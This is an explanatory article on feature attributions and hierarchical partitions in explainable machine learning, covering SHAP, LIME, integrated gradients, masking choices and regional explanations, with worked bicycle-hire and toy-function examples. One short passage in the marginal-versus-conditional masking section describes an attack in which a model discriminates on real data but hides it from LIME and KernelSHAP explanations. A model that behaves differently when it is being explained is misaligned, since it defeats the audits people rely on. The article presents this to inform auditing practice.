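# Feature attributions and hierarchical partitions as explanations of machine learning models

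## What is being explained, and the terms needed

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each input feature of a machine learning model, that measure how much each feature contributes to the model's predictions. A hierarchical partition divides the possible inputs into regions by successive splits, chosen so that the model behaves more simply inside each region than it does overall. Both are tools of explainable machine learning, which tries to describe in human terms how a trained model gets from its inputs to its outputs. One score per feature describes a model well only where the features act more or less independently, and a partition can mark out the regions where they do.

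### The model as a function

Here, a trained model is a function that takes a list of named feature values, x, and returns a number, F(x). Many methods of explanation don't require knowing how the model computes that number. Bicycle hire is a recurring example in this literature. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict hourly rentals from about 17,000 records of the Capital Bikeshare system for 2011 and 2012. The ten features were year, month, hour, holiday, weekday, working day, weather type, temperature, humidity and wind speed. On hours it had not seen, the model's root-mean-square error was 43 rentals. The standard deviation of hourly rentals was 181, so the model accounts for roughly 94% of their variance. This accuracy matters because an explanation of F describes the model, and it applies to actual rentals only as far as F predicts them well.

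A much smaller function is easier to follow by hand. The four predictions below are invented, but they follow the real pattern, in which rentals peak at commuting times on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

| | 8:00 | 13:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Working day | 400 | 200 |
| Non-working day | 100 | 300 |

A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as the 400 for a particular Tuesday at 8:00, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The two can give very different impressions of the same feature. Moving the hour from 8:00 to 13:00 lowers the prediction by 200 on a working day and raises it by 200 on a non-working day. The average over the two kinds of day is 250 at both hours, so a global plot of the hour effect is a flat line, which is correct as an average but doesn't describe any actual day.

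Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, call this loss of information aggregation bias. They found it in the real rental data, where the averaged curve for hour hides the difference between working days and other days. The curve for a single record is an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, and the average of those curves is a partial dependence plot. Averaging the curves separately for each kind of day gives a regional explanation, which is intermediate between local and global explanations.

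### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Some models need no separate explanation, at least in principle, because people can inspect them directly. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, include small decision trees, rule lists, scoring systems and additive models in this group. Other models need post-hoc explanations, which are computed after training, often just by querying the model. Models that people can inspect directly are usually somewhat less accurate. Vidal and Ferry observe that a single decision tree is rarely competitive on complex prediction tasks, where ensembles of hundreds of trees still dominate. They also warn that post-hoc explanations can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation.

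The claim that a model is "readable by design" needs checking. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the example of attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that control how much each word draws on the others. Several researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether they reflect the basis of the model's decisions.

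The idea of explaining one model with another dates from the mid-1990s. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik had trained neural networks classify as many examples as the method needed, then grew decision trees from the results. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's predictions near a single input. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work.

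### Decision trees as partitions

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about feature values. Each question is called a split and compares a feature with a threshold. For example, a split might test whether the temperature is at most 15 degrees. Records at or below the threshold go one way and the rest go the other. Each path ends at a leaf, and the tree makes the same prediction for every record that reaches it. The depth of the tree is the number of splits on its longest path, so a tree of depth three has at most eight leaves.

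Each leaf also corresponds to a box in the input space, bounded by the thresholds on the path from the root to that leaf. The boxes do not overlap and together cover every possible input, so a tree partitions the input space as well as making predictions. One can keep the boxes and replace the single number in each with, for example, a set of feature scores.

The usual way to grow a tree is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Leo Breiman and colleagues introduced in 1984. For a numerical target, the version that scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* documents goes as follows:

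1. Put all the training records in one node.
2. For every feature and every threshold midway between two neighbouring observed values, divide the records in two and compute the mean squared deviation from the average on each side, weighting each side by its number of records.
3. Keep the feature and threshold with the lowest result, then repeat the search separately inside each half.
4. Stop when the tree reaches a set depth, when a node holds too few records, or when the best split improves too little. Each leaf predicts the average of its records.

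The original CART grows a large tree without a stopping rule of this kind, then prunes it back to the size with the lowest error on held-out data (Loh, 2014, *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees*).

If the four numbers in the table are the targets, their mean squared deviation from their mean of 250 is 12,500 before any split. Splitting on working day reduces it to 10,000, while splitting on hour leaves it at 12,500 because both columns average 250. CART therefore splits on working day first, then on hour within each half, and ends with four leaves and no error.

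The procedure is greedy, meaning that it chooses the best split at each step without looking ahead. If we subtract 50 from both working-day predictions and add 50 to the other two, the table's top row becomes 350 and 150, and its bottom row 150 and 350. Splitting on either feature alone then doesn't reduce the error. A procedure that splits only when the error falls will therefore stop at the root, even though two levels of splits would reproduce the table exactly. Greedy search is still used because finding the best possible tree is computationally intractable in general (NP-complete). Exact methods have nonetheless become practical for some problems, and Vidal and Ferry cite several studies in which globally optimal trees gained a few percentage points of accuracy on new data.

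Greedy search also favours features with many distinct values, since these offer more thresholds to try. Hour has up to 23 thresholds, while working day has one. If neither were related to rentals, the search would still be more likely to split on hour, as Loh points out for the general case. The order of a tree's splits can therefore reflect this bias as well as the features' relationship to rentals.

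### Interactions and the functional decomposition

Two features interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. In the table, hour and working day interact strongly. Under the formal definition Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu gave in 2008, features j and k interact if the squared mixed second derivative of F with respect to both has an average above zero. If feature j interacts with no other feature, F can be written as the sum of a function of xⱼ alone and a function of all the other features. This form is more useful for models built from trees, because their outputs change in steps and so have a derivative of zero almost everywhere, however strong the interaction.

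The functional decomposition extends this separation to every combination of features:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…d(x)

Here the constant f₀ is the average prediction. The terms fᵢ are main effects of single features, fᵢⱼ are interactions of pairs, and so on up to a term for all d features. The term for a group of features is the average of F over all the features outside the group, minus the terms for every smaller group inside it, including f₀.

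With all four cells of the table equally common, the constant is 250. The average at 8:00 is also 250, so the main effect of hour is zero. Working days average 300, which gives working day a main effect of +50. The prediction of 400 for a working day at 8:00 then breaks down as

400 = 250 + 0 (hour) + 50 (working day) + 100 (hour and working day together).

The hour has no main effect, though changing it moves every prediction by 200. Its score for this prediction is 0 if a method ignores the interaction, 50 if it shares the interaction equally between the two features, and 100 if it counts the interaction in full. Much of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from this choice. Splitting on working day removes the interaction, so there is no longer a choice to make. Within the working-day region, the constant is 300 and the main effect of 8:00 is +100.

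The decomposition always exists, but it is unique only once one fixes the distribution used for the averaging, as *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) makes explicit. Suppose working days outnumber other days five to two, as in an ordinary week. The same prediction now breaks down, to the nearest whole number, as 271 + 43 + 29 + 57. Hour, which had no main effect before, now has one of 43, although the model is the same.

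When features are correlated and the averaging accounts for that correlation, an interaction in the decomposition may reflect the data rather than the model. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, give the example of a linear function that just adds two correlated features. Its decomposition under this kind of averaging still contains a non-zero interaction term.

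The number of terms doubles with every added feature, so the rental model's ten features give 1,024 terms. That is too many for people to read as an explanation. Attributions compress the terms into one score per feature, while partitioning methods search for regions where most of the higher-order terms are close to zero.

### Two kinds of hierarchy

The word "hierarchical" has two meanings in this literature. One describes a partition that divides the space of all inputs into nested sets of records, such as all hours, then working days, then working days before dawn. Each set in this sequence holds fewer records than the one before, but every record still has all ten features.

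A hierarchy of feature groups instead divides a single input. For one Tuesday at 8:00, the ten features might form a calendar group and a weather group, and the calendar group might split into time of day and type of day, with a score for each group at each level. For a model that classifies text, the groups could be words, phrases and clauses. The word "partition" on its own will always mean a division of the input space. The two structures can be used together. The regional method of Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues can score groups of features inside each region, which they recommend where features belong together naturally, as with genetic or sensor data.

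### Fidelity, faithfulness and stability

Fidelity is one measure of how good an explanation is. It applies to a surrogate, a simple model trained to reproduce the predictions of a complex one, and describes how closely the two models' predictions match. Craven and Shavlik counted the share of test examples on which their tree and the neural network gave the same class, and got between 85.7% and 95.9% on four datasets. Accuracy, by contrast, compares predictions with the truth.

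Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg define it in terms of the "reasoning process" behind a prediction, and separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, refer instead to the model's behaviour for a particular input. They also note that some authors use "fidelity" as a synonym for faithfulness. Behaviour is easier to work with than a reasoning process, because anyone who can query the model can change an input and see how the output changes.

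Stability is how little an explanation changes when we use a new random seed or data sample, change the input slightly, or retrain the model. Decision trees are known to be unstable. According to the scikit-learn documentation, small variations in the data can produce a completely different tree. Stability is not always desirable, because a faithful explanation has to change if the retrained model behaves differently.

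An explanation of a model trained on the rental data can have perfect fidelity and be stable but still be unfaithful. A day counts as a working day exactly when it is neither a weekend nor a holiday, so the working-day column can be worked out from the weekday and holiday columns. A model could depend on the hour and the working-day column and ignore weekday and holiday. An auditor whose copy of the data lacks the working-day column could then fit a deep enough tree to the model's predictions. The tree would split on weekday and holiday instead and match the model on every hour in the records, so its fidelity would be perfect. With plenty of data, fresh samples would lead to much the same tree, so it would also be stable. But it would be unfaithful, because it would attribute the predictions to two features that have no effect on them.

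To expose the error, the auditor would have to query the model with an impossible record, a Sunday marked as a working day. The model would return its working-day forecast and the tree its Sunday forecast, though the two never differ on real records. The error is harmless for someone planning where to put bicycles, but the tree gives the wrong answer to someone asking what a fault in the working-day column would do to the forecasts.

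Researchers who offer high fidelity as evidence of faithfulness assume, often tacitly, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identified this assumption, which fails here. They doubt that any explanation simpler than the model can be faithful everywhere, because it must leave something out. They propose grading faithfulness by degree, and one of their suggestions is to grade it separately for different parts of the input space.

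## How features are scored

Attribution methods have dozens of names, but most differ in only three choices. *GRANITE*, by Herbinger and colleagues, describes an attribution as a sequence of three operations, a scheme adapted from Fumagalli and colleagues. The first operation, masking, hides some features from the model. The second measures the model's behavior with the remaining features, and the third turns those measurements into one score per feature.

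Their example is a function of four features:

F(x) = 3·X₁·X₂ + X₃ + 2·X₄

X₁ has a standard normal distribution. X₂ and X₃ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and X₄ is normal with mean X₃ and variance 1. For the input x = (1, 1, 1, 2) the prediction is 3 + 1 + 4 = 8, while the average prediction is 0. X₁ and X₂ matter only in combination, and X₃ and X₄ are correlated. Most disagreements between methods come from one of these two properties.

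### Masking

A model needs a value for every feature, so removing a feature means replacing its value. Let S be the set of features we keep and xₛ their values in the input. The remaining features, R, get either their values bᵣ from a fixed reference input, called the baseline, or values Xᵣ drawn at random from the data.

| Masking | Prediction from the features in S |
|---|---|
| Baseline | F(xₛ, bᵣ) |
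| Marginal | average of F(xₛ, Xᵣ), with Xᵣ drawn from all the data |
| Conditional | average of F(xₛ, Xᵣ), with Xᵣ drawn only from data where Xₛ = xₛ |

Suppose we keep only the temperature, 35 degrees, from a bicycle-hire record. Baseline masking pairs it with one fixed set of values for the other nine features. Marginal masking pairs it with the other nine values from every record in turn, including those from January nights. Conditional masking uses only records from hot days.

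If we keep only X₄ = 2 in the four-feature example, the other terms average to zero under marginal masking, so the prediction is 2·2 = 4. Half of the inputs in that average have X₃ = −1, for which an X₄ of 2 is three standard deviations above its mean. Conditional masking instead weights each value of X₃ by its probability given X₄ = 2. The odds that X₃ is 1 rather than −1 are then e⁴ to 1, or about 55 to 1, so the expected value of X₃ is tanh 2, about 0.96, and the prediction is about 4.96.

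Marginal and conditional masking give the same result when the features are independent. If F is linear, marginal masking is the same as baseline masking with each feature's mean as its baseline. Fumagalli and colleagues prove both results. They also mention a less common alternative, retraining the model without the feature. The score then reflects the fitting procedure as well as the trained model.

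### What is measured

The second choice is the quantity v(S) that we compute for each set of features S. For a local explanation, v(S) is the masked prediction. For a global explanation, it can be the variance of the masked predictions across the dataset, which measures how much the features in S make the predictions vary. It can also be the negative of the model's average loss, so that a higher v(S) means more accurate predictions. Of these three quantities, only the loss requires the true outcomes in addition to the model and the inputs.

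### Counting interactions

The third choice is how to get from v to a score for feature i. With D standing for the set of all d features, the simplest options compare two values of v:

- Pure effect: v({i}) − v(∅), the change when feature i is the only one we reveal.
- Full effect: v(D) − v(D without i), the change when feature i is the last one we reveal.

The partial effect is the Shapley value, which averages the change over every set of features that could come before i:

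φᵢ = Σ [s! (d − s − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and s is the number of features in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when we reveal all d features in random order.

For X₁ under marginal masking, the three options give 0, 3 and 1.5, and each is the correct answer to a different question.

- If we learn only that X₁ = 1, how far does the expected prediction move? It doesn't move, because X₂ is as likely to be −1 as 1.
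- If we already know the other three features, how much does X₁ add? It adds 3.
- How much does X₁ add on average if we learn the features in random order? It adds 0 when it comes before X₂ and 3 when it comes after, and each happens half the time, so the answer is 1.5.

X₃ and X₄ do not interact with other features, so under marginal masking their scores are 1 and 4 whichever option we choose. Conditional masking changes these scores considerably.

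| Scores at x = (1, 1, 1, 2) | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, pure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Marginal, SHAP | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Marginal, full | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Conditional, pure | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4.96 | 7.96 |
| Conditional, SHAP | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.52 | 3.48 | 8 |
| Conditional, full | 3 | 3 | 0.04 | 2 | 8.04 |

The conditional pure score of X₃ is 3 because learning that X₃ = 1 also raises the expected value of X₄ from 0 to 1. Its full score is close to zero because someone who knows that X₄ = 2 can already be almost certain that X₃ is 1. The pure score therefore measures what we learn about the prediction from a feature's value, while the full score measures only what we learn from it after we know the other features.

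The two SHAP rows sum to exactly 8, the difference between this prediction and the average. Shapley values always sum to v(D) − v(∅), whatever v is, a property called efficiency. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one scoring rule has both efficiency and three other properties. Interchangeable features must get equal scores (symmetry), a feature that never changes v must get zero (the dummy property), and the scores for a weighted sum of two games must be the same weighted sum of their scores (linearity).

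The proof uses the fact that any v is a sum of simple games. In each game, one group of features earns a fixed amount if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. Features outside the group change nothing, so they get zero. The members are interchangeable, so they must share the amount equally. Linearity then lets us add up the results across games. In the example, the term 3·X₁·X₂ is a simple game worth 3 to the pair, so each feature gets 1.5.

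By the same argument, an interaction among s features counts toward each of their scores with weight 0 for the pure effect, 1/s for the Shapley value and 1 for the full effect.

These differences can change the sign of a score. Fumagalli and colleagues applied the scheme to a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews from −1 to 1. The model rated the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" 0.81, against a baseline of 0.54. The pure effect of "but" was negative, while its Shapley value and full effect were positive. The word lowers the rating on its own but raises it in combination with "bad" and "enjoyable". A user who saw only one of these scores could not tell that the word's effect comes mainly from its interactions with other words.

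### Effect curves

An ICE curve shows how the prediction for one record changes as one feature varies over its whole range and the record's other features stay fixed. A partial dependence plot averages these curves. In the example, the ICE curve for X₁ is a line with slope 3 if the record has X₂ = 1 and slope −3 if it has X₂ = −1. The partial dependence plot for X₁ is flat.

In the three-step scheme, a feature's partial dependence minus the average prediction is its pure effect under marginal masking. The actual prediction minus a point on the ICE curve is a full effect under baseline masking, with that point as the baseline. *GRANITE* notes that a single ICE curve uses only one record's values for the other features, but all the curves together reflect the marginal distribution of those features.

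A SHAP dependence plot shows a feature's SHAP values against the feature's own values, with one point per record. For X₁, the plot has two crossing lines with slopes of 1.5 and −1.5, half as steep as the ICE curves. In both plots, the two slopes indicate an interaction but don't identify the feature responsible. Colouring the points by another feature can help, but Herbinger and colleagues warn in their earlier paper on feature effects that clear patterns are hard to find when the interactions are complex.

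Partial dependence relies on marginal masking, so with correlated features it includes predictions for unrealistic inputs. One alternative is the M plot, which averages conditionally. Its curve for X₄ is 2·X₄ + tanh X₄, so it mixes in the effect of X₃. Accumulated local effects (ALE), a method that Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu published in 2020, avoids both problems here. It works as follows:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals.
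2. For each record in an interval, move the feature to the interval's upper end and then to its lower end, leaving the other features alone, and subtract the two predictions.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, then shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

Each record moves only a short distance from its real values, so the method rarely uses predictions for unrealistic inputs. X₃ stays the same in every subtraction, so it cancels out, and the ALE curve for X₄ is 2·X₄. The curve for X₁ is still flat because the positive and negative slopes average to zero. ALE fits the scheme only loosely. Fumagalli and colleagues class it as a pure effect under conditional masking of the function's derivative, and say its exact relation to F is hard to state.

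### Scores for a whole dataset

With variance as the measure, the total for the example is 22. The interaction 3·X₁·X₂ accounts for 9 of this, and X₃ and X₄ together account for the other 13. The pure effect of X₁ is 0 and its full effect is 9. When features are independent, pure and full effects are the unscaled first-order and total Sobol indices from sensitivity analysis. They are harder to interpret for correlated features such as X₃ and X₄, because the covariance enters some scores and not others. For example, the full effect of X₄ is 12, of which 4 comes from its covariance with X₃.

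The gap between pure and full effects can be just as wide in trained models. In a model of Californian house prices, Fumagalli and colleagues found that median income had almost no pure effect on the variance of predictions but a large full effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude. A ranking by pure effects would have put income near the bottom. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic counts only the share of the variance that comes from a feature's interactions with all the others. For X₁, this share is 9/22, or about 0.41.

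Permutation importance measures how much the model's loss rises, usually after shuffling one feature's column so that each record gets another record's value. This is a full effect under marginal masking. Conditional importance shuffles the values only among records that are similar in their other features. Suppose F predicts the outcome perfectly and loss is squared error. Marginal masking then gives X₁ a score of 9, X₃ a score of 1 and X₄ a score of 8. Conditional masking leaves X₁ at 9 but reduces X₃ to 0.45 and X₄ to 4, because each can partly stand in for the other.

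These numbers follow the definition in the scheme, which averages the predictions over the replacement values before computing the loss. Shuffling a column instead computes the loss for each replacement separately, which doubles every score in this example, to 18 for X₁, 2 for X₃ and 16 for X₄. The order of the features is the same here, but scores from the two versions shouldn't be compared.

The SAGE method also uses loss but divides it among the features with Shapley values. In theory it uses conditional masking, but its implementation uses marginal masking. The table places the main methods in the scheme and gives the scores of X₁ and X₄ under each. The local scores are for x = (1, 1, 1, 2), and the ICE row uses a baseline of 0.

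| Method | Masking | Measured | Interactions | X₁ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE curve | baseline | prediction | full | 3 | 4 |
| Partial dependence | marginal | prediction | pure | 0 | 4 |
| Marginal SHAP | marginal | prediction | partial | 1.5 | 4 |
| Conditional SHAP | conditional | prediction | partial | 1.5 | 3.48 |
| First-order Sobol index, unscaled | marginal | variance | pure | 0 | 8 |
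| Total Sobol index, unscaled | marginal | variance | full | 9 | 12 |
| SAGE, as implemented | marginal | loss | partial | 4.5 | 10 |
| Permutation importance | marginal | loss | full | 9 | 8 |
| Conditional importance | conditional | loss | full | 9 | 4 |

Permutation importance ranks X₁ above X₄, while SAGE ranks X₄ far above X₁, though the model, data and loss are identical.

Not every method fits these three choices. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey 105 works and classify local methods by five choices. The value function and the reference input correspond roughly to masking. The other three are the path between the reference and the input, the distribution of artificial inputs around the input, and the rule for passing scores back through a neural network layer by layer. LIME depends mainly on the distribution of artificial inputs, and integrated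 gradients on the path. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them, which includes the baseline, the value function, the number of samples and the random seeds.

### LIME

LIME fits its simple model in five steps:

1. Create many altered copies of the input, for example by switching some of its features to baseline values.
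2. Get the model's prediction for each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted predictions, usually with a penalty that keeps the number of features small.
5. Report the linear model's coefficients as the scores.

The weights in step 3 determine how LIME treats interactions. Suppose we switch features to 0, use all 16 combinations and leave out the penalty. X₁ scores 1.5 if every copy has equal weight, 2 if the weight halves with each feature we switch off, and about 2.7 if it falls to a tenth each time. A narrow neighbourhood gives most of the weight to copies in which X₂ is still present, so the score approaches the full effect of 3. The user chooses how narrow the neighbourhood is, and this choice can nearly double a score.

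The scores also need not add up. In the version where weights halve, the linear model predicts 7.67 for the original input instead of 8. In practice LIME draws the copies at random, so its scores can change between runs. A variant called MAPLE uses the training records instead of artificial copies. It takes the weights from a tree ensemble, so two records count as close if the trees tend to put them in the same leaves.

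### Computing Shapley values

The Shapley formula uses v(S) for every set of features, and d features have 2ᵈ sets. The four-feature example needs 16 evaluations, the ten-feature rental model needs 1,024, and a model with 30 features would need more than a billion. Under marginal masking, each evaluation is an average over background records, so with 1,000 records, scoring the features for one rental forecast takes about a million calls to the model. Pure and full effects need only two evaluations of v per feature.

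The simplest shortcut is to sample random orders of the features. For each order, we reveal the features one by one and record how much each changes v. We then average each feature's changes over many orders. The estimate is unbiased, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders.

KernelSHAP, which comes from the original SHAP paper, uses LIME's regression with a particular choice of weights. A copy that keeps k of the d features gets the weight

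(d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. With four features, copies that keep one or three get a weight of 1/4, and copies that keep two get 1/8. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d, so the linear model has to match F exactly for the complete input and for the fully masked one. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, no penalty and every possible copy, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. Using every copy would cost as much as the original formula, so KernelSHAP samples a small fraction of them and accepts some error.

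TreeSHAP calculates exact Shapley values for ensembles of decision trees. It saves time because many sets of features let an input follow the same branches, so they don't have to be evaluated separately. TreeSHAP passes through each tree once and counts how many sets of each size lead to each leaf. Sarpong and Commey give its running time as proportional to T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of five, that is on the order of 80,000 steps, however many features the data has.

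TreeSHAP values are exact only for a chosen form of masking, and TreeSHAP offers two. Marginal masking uses a set of background records. Path-dependent masking follows both branches whenever a split tests a masked feature, and weights them by the share of training records that went each way. For example, one tree splits the small rental table by working day, then by hour. If we mask working day, keep the hour at 8:00, and half the training records are working days, v is the average of 400 and 100, or 250. The path-dependent version is a rough approximation to conditional masking, since it uses only the information in the tree's own splits. Fumagalli and colleagues caution that it can have significant drawbacks in practice. The two versions give different scores when features are correlated, so two analysts can report different exact TreeSHAP values for the same forecast.

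### Integrated gradients

For neural networks and other differentiable models, the gradient shows how quickly the prediction changes with each feature. The gradient at the input alone can be misleading, as Sarpong and Commey show with the function 1 − e^(−5x). The function rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. A score based on that slope would make the feature look unimportant.

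Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline b to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

In practice, one computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line, averages it for each feature, and multiplies the average by the feature's change from b to x. The scores sum to F(x) − F(b), apart from numerical error in the averages. For the function above, the score is the full 0.993.

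In the four-feature example with a baseline of zeros, the gradient for X₁ is 3·X₂. This gradient averages 1.5 as X₂ rises from 0 to 1 along the line, so integrated gradients gives X₁ a score of 1.5, the same as its SHAP value. The two methods can also give different scores. For the function X₁²·X₂, with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, baseline Shapley values give each feature 1/2. Integrated gradients gives 2/3 to X₁ and 1/3 to X₂, because it divides an interaction according to the power of each feature in it.

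The baseline has a large influence on the scores. X₂ is never 0, so we might prefer a baseline where it is 1 or −1. If it is 1 and the other baseline values stay at 0, X₁ scores 3 and X₂ scores 0. If it is −1, the scores are swapped. In each case the scores correctly explain the difference from that baseline, and baseline Shapley values give the same numbers. Any feature that equals its baseline value scores 0. With an all-black baseline for images, for example, black pixels always score 0, even if the model relies on their being black.

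Expected gradients reduces this dependence by averaging the scores over many baselines drawn from the data. In the example, X₁ gets the average of 3 and 0, which is again 1.5. The approach amounts to marginal masking. None of these gradient methods is useful for the rental model, because it is an ensemble of trees and its output changes only in steps.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have long disputed whether to use marginal or conditional masking. Hugh Chen and colleagues titled their 2020 paper on this choice "True to the Model or True to the Data?" In papers and software, the marginal version is often called interventional SHAP and the conditional version observational SHAP.

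The argument for marginal masking is that an explanation of a model should give a score of 0 to any feature the model doesn't use. Suppose we delete X₃ from the model in the example, so that F = 3·X₁·X₂ + 2·X₄, but leave it in the data. Marginal SHAP gives X₃ a score of 0 and X₄ a score of 4. Conditional SHAP gives them 1 and 3, because knowing X₃ still helps to predict X₄. The dummy property doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to features that never change v, and under conditional masking X₃ does change v.

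Fumagalli and colleagues saw the same effect in an experiment with four features, one of which the true function did not use. When all the correlations were 0.9, the conditional pure effect of the irrelevant feature was as high as those of the other three. Dominik Janzing, Lenon Minorics and Patrick Blöbaum argue that conditional scores confuse association with causation, and recommend marginal masking for almost all uses. Their argument is about what causes the model's output, and even a marginal score doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the feature in the real world.

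Supporters of conditional masking argue that marginal scores depend on predictions for inputs that never occur. The rental model was never trained on a Sunday marked as a working day, so its forecast for one is an extrapolation. Marginal masking averages many such forecasts into the scores. Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland object that this can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features.

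It can also be exploited. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Dylan Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminates on real data but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP generate, so the explanations show no discrimination. Conditional masking would be harder to exploit in this way because it uses realistic inputs.

Its main practical difficulty is estimating the conditional distributions. Aas and colleagues fit a multivariate normal distribution or a copula, which models the dependence between features separately from their individual distributions. Christopher Frye and colleagues train a generative model to fill in the missing features. The *GRANITE* software more simply groups records into bins or decision tree leaves and averages within each group. Errors in any of these estimates carry over into the scores, and the user may not be able to tell them apart from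 the model's behaviour.

Much of the disagreement over marginal and conditional scores can be resolved by specifying what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know how a fault in the working-day column would affect the forecasts needs a marginal score, because the fault would produce the same unrealistic inputs that are used to compute that score. Someone checking whether a lender's decisions are related to gender might learn a good deal from a conditional score, even if the model never receives gender as an input. The marginal score would be uninformative here because it is always zero for a feature the model doesn't use. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey suggest marginal TreeSHAP as the default, with a discussion of conditional scores where columns are related by definition, as working day and weekday are.

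The marginal score seems better for describing F itself, provided that the model's predictions for unusual inputs are reasonable, which often nobody has checked. The two kinds of score are the same where features are independent, so another option is to divide the data into regions where the features are nearly independent and compute the scores within each one.

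## How the input space is split into regions with simpler explanations

Different attribution methods often rank the features of the same model differently, which Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues called the disagreement problem in a 2022 paper. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (2024), Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues trained a random forest on the bicycle-hire records and scored its ten features in three ways. Permutation importance ranked working day second, SHAP ranked it fourth, and a score based on partial dependence gave it no importance.

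Disagreement between attribution methods does little harm to an analyst who knows what each score measures, but it matters more when a bank has to choose one explanation to show a rejected applicant. Some researchers have proposed averaging the rankings, or reporting only the top features on which the methods agree. Others penalize disagreement during training, which tends to make the model more linear. Laberge and colleagues object that averaging and filtering don't explain the cause of the disagreement. They instead divide the inputs into regions where that cause is weak or absent.

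### Why methods disagree

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger and colleagues say that two explanations disagree only if they measure the same quantity for the same features or groups, but differ because of their masking or their treatment of interactions. A difference between a local score and a global score doesn't count, because they measure different quantities.

Suppose first that two methods use the same masking, and therefore the same v. The interaction of a group of features S is the part of v(S) that its smaller subsets don't account for:

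Δ(S) = Σ (−1)^(s − l) · v(L)

The sum runs over all subsets L of S, and s and l are the numbers of features in S and L. For a pair, this is v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅). The score of feature i is then

φᵢ = Δ({i}) + Σ w(s) · Δ(S)

where the sum runs over all groups that contain i and at least one other feature, and w(s) is the weight given earlier (0 for pure, 1/s for partial and 1 for full effects). When we subtract one method's score from another's, Δ({i}) cancels and only interaction terms remain:

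φᵢ − φ′ᵢ = Σ [w(s) − w′(s)] · Δ(S)

The four-feature example F(x) = 3·X₁·X₂ + X₃ + 2·X₄ illustrates GRANITE's first result. At the input (1, 1, 1, 2), marginal masking gives Δ({1,2}) = 3, so the full score of X₁ is 3 above its pure score and 1.5 above its SHAP value.

The interactions in this result are interactions in v, and they can come from correlated features as well as from the model. Under conditional masking, v({3}) is 3, v({4}) is 4.96 and v({3,4}) is 5. Δ({3,4}) is therefore −2.96, which is the gap between the full and pure scores of X₃.

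Now suppose that two methods treat interactions in the same way, but one uses conditional masking and the other marginal masking. Let r be the probability of the masked values given the features we keep, divided by their probability without that information. The two versions of a masked prediction differ by

δ(S) = average of (r(Xᵣ) − 1) · F(xₛ, Xᵣ)

with Xᵣ drawn marginally. Herbinger and colleagues prove that the difference between the two local scores is the score that the same interaction rule gives to δ. If the features are independent, r is always 1 and δ is zero. The corresponding formulas for variance and loss have extra terms, but these also vanish under independence.

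We can check this by keeping only X₄ = 2. The ratio r is 1.964 for X₃ = 1, where the average prediction is 5, and 0.036 for X₃ = −1, where the average prediction is 3. So δ is (0.964 × 5 − 0.964 × 3)/2 = 0.964, the difference between the conditional prediction of 4.96 and the marginal prediction of 4.

### Choosing splits that reduce disagreement

Both results suggest computing explanations inside regions where interactions are weak or features are nearly independent. A regional explanation uses the same formulas as before, but draws all replacement values from the records in one region. For a region Ω and two methods with scores φ and φ′, the regional disagreement is

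R(Ω) = average over records in Ω of Σᵢ (φᵢ − φ′ᵢ)²

The absolute difference can replace the square. For global scores there is only one set of scores per region, so the average is unnecessary. GRANITE looks for regions Ω₁ to Ω_K that minimise

R(Ω₁) + … + R(Ω_K) + α·K

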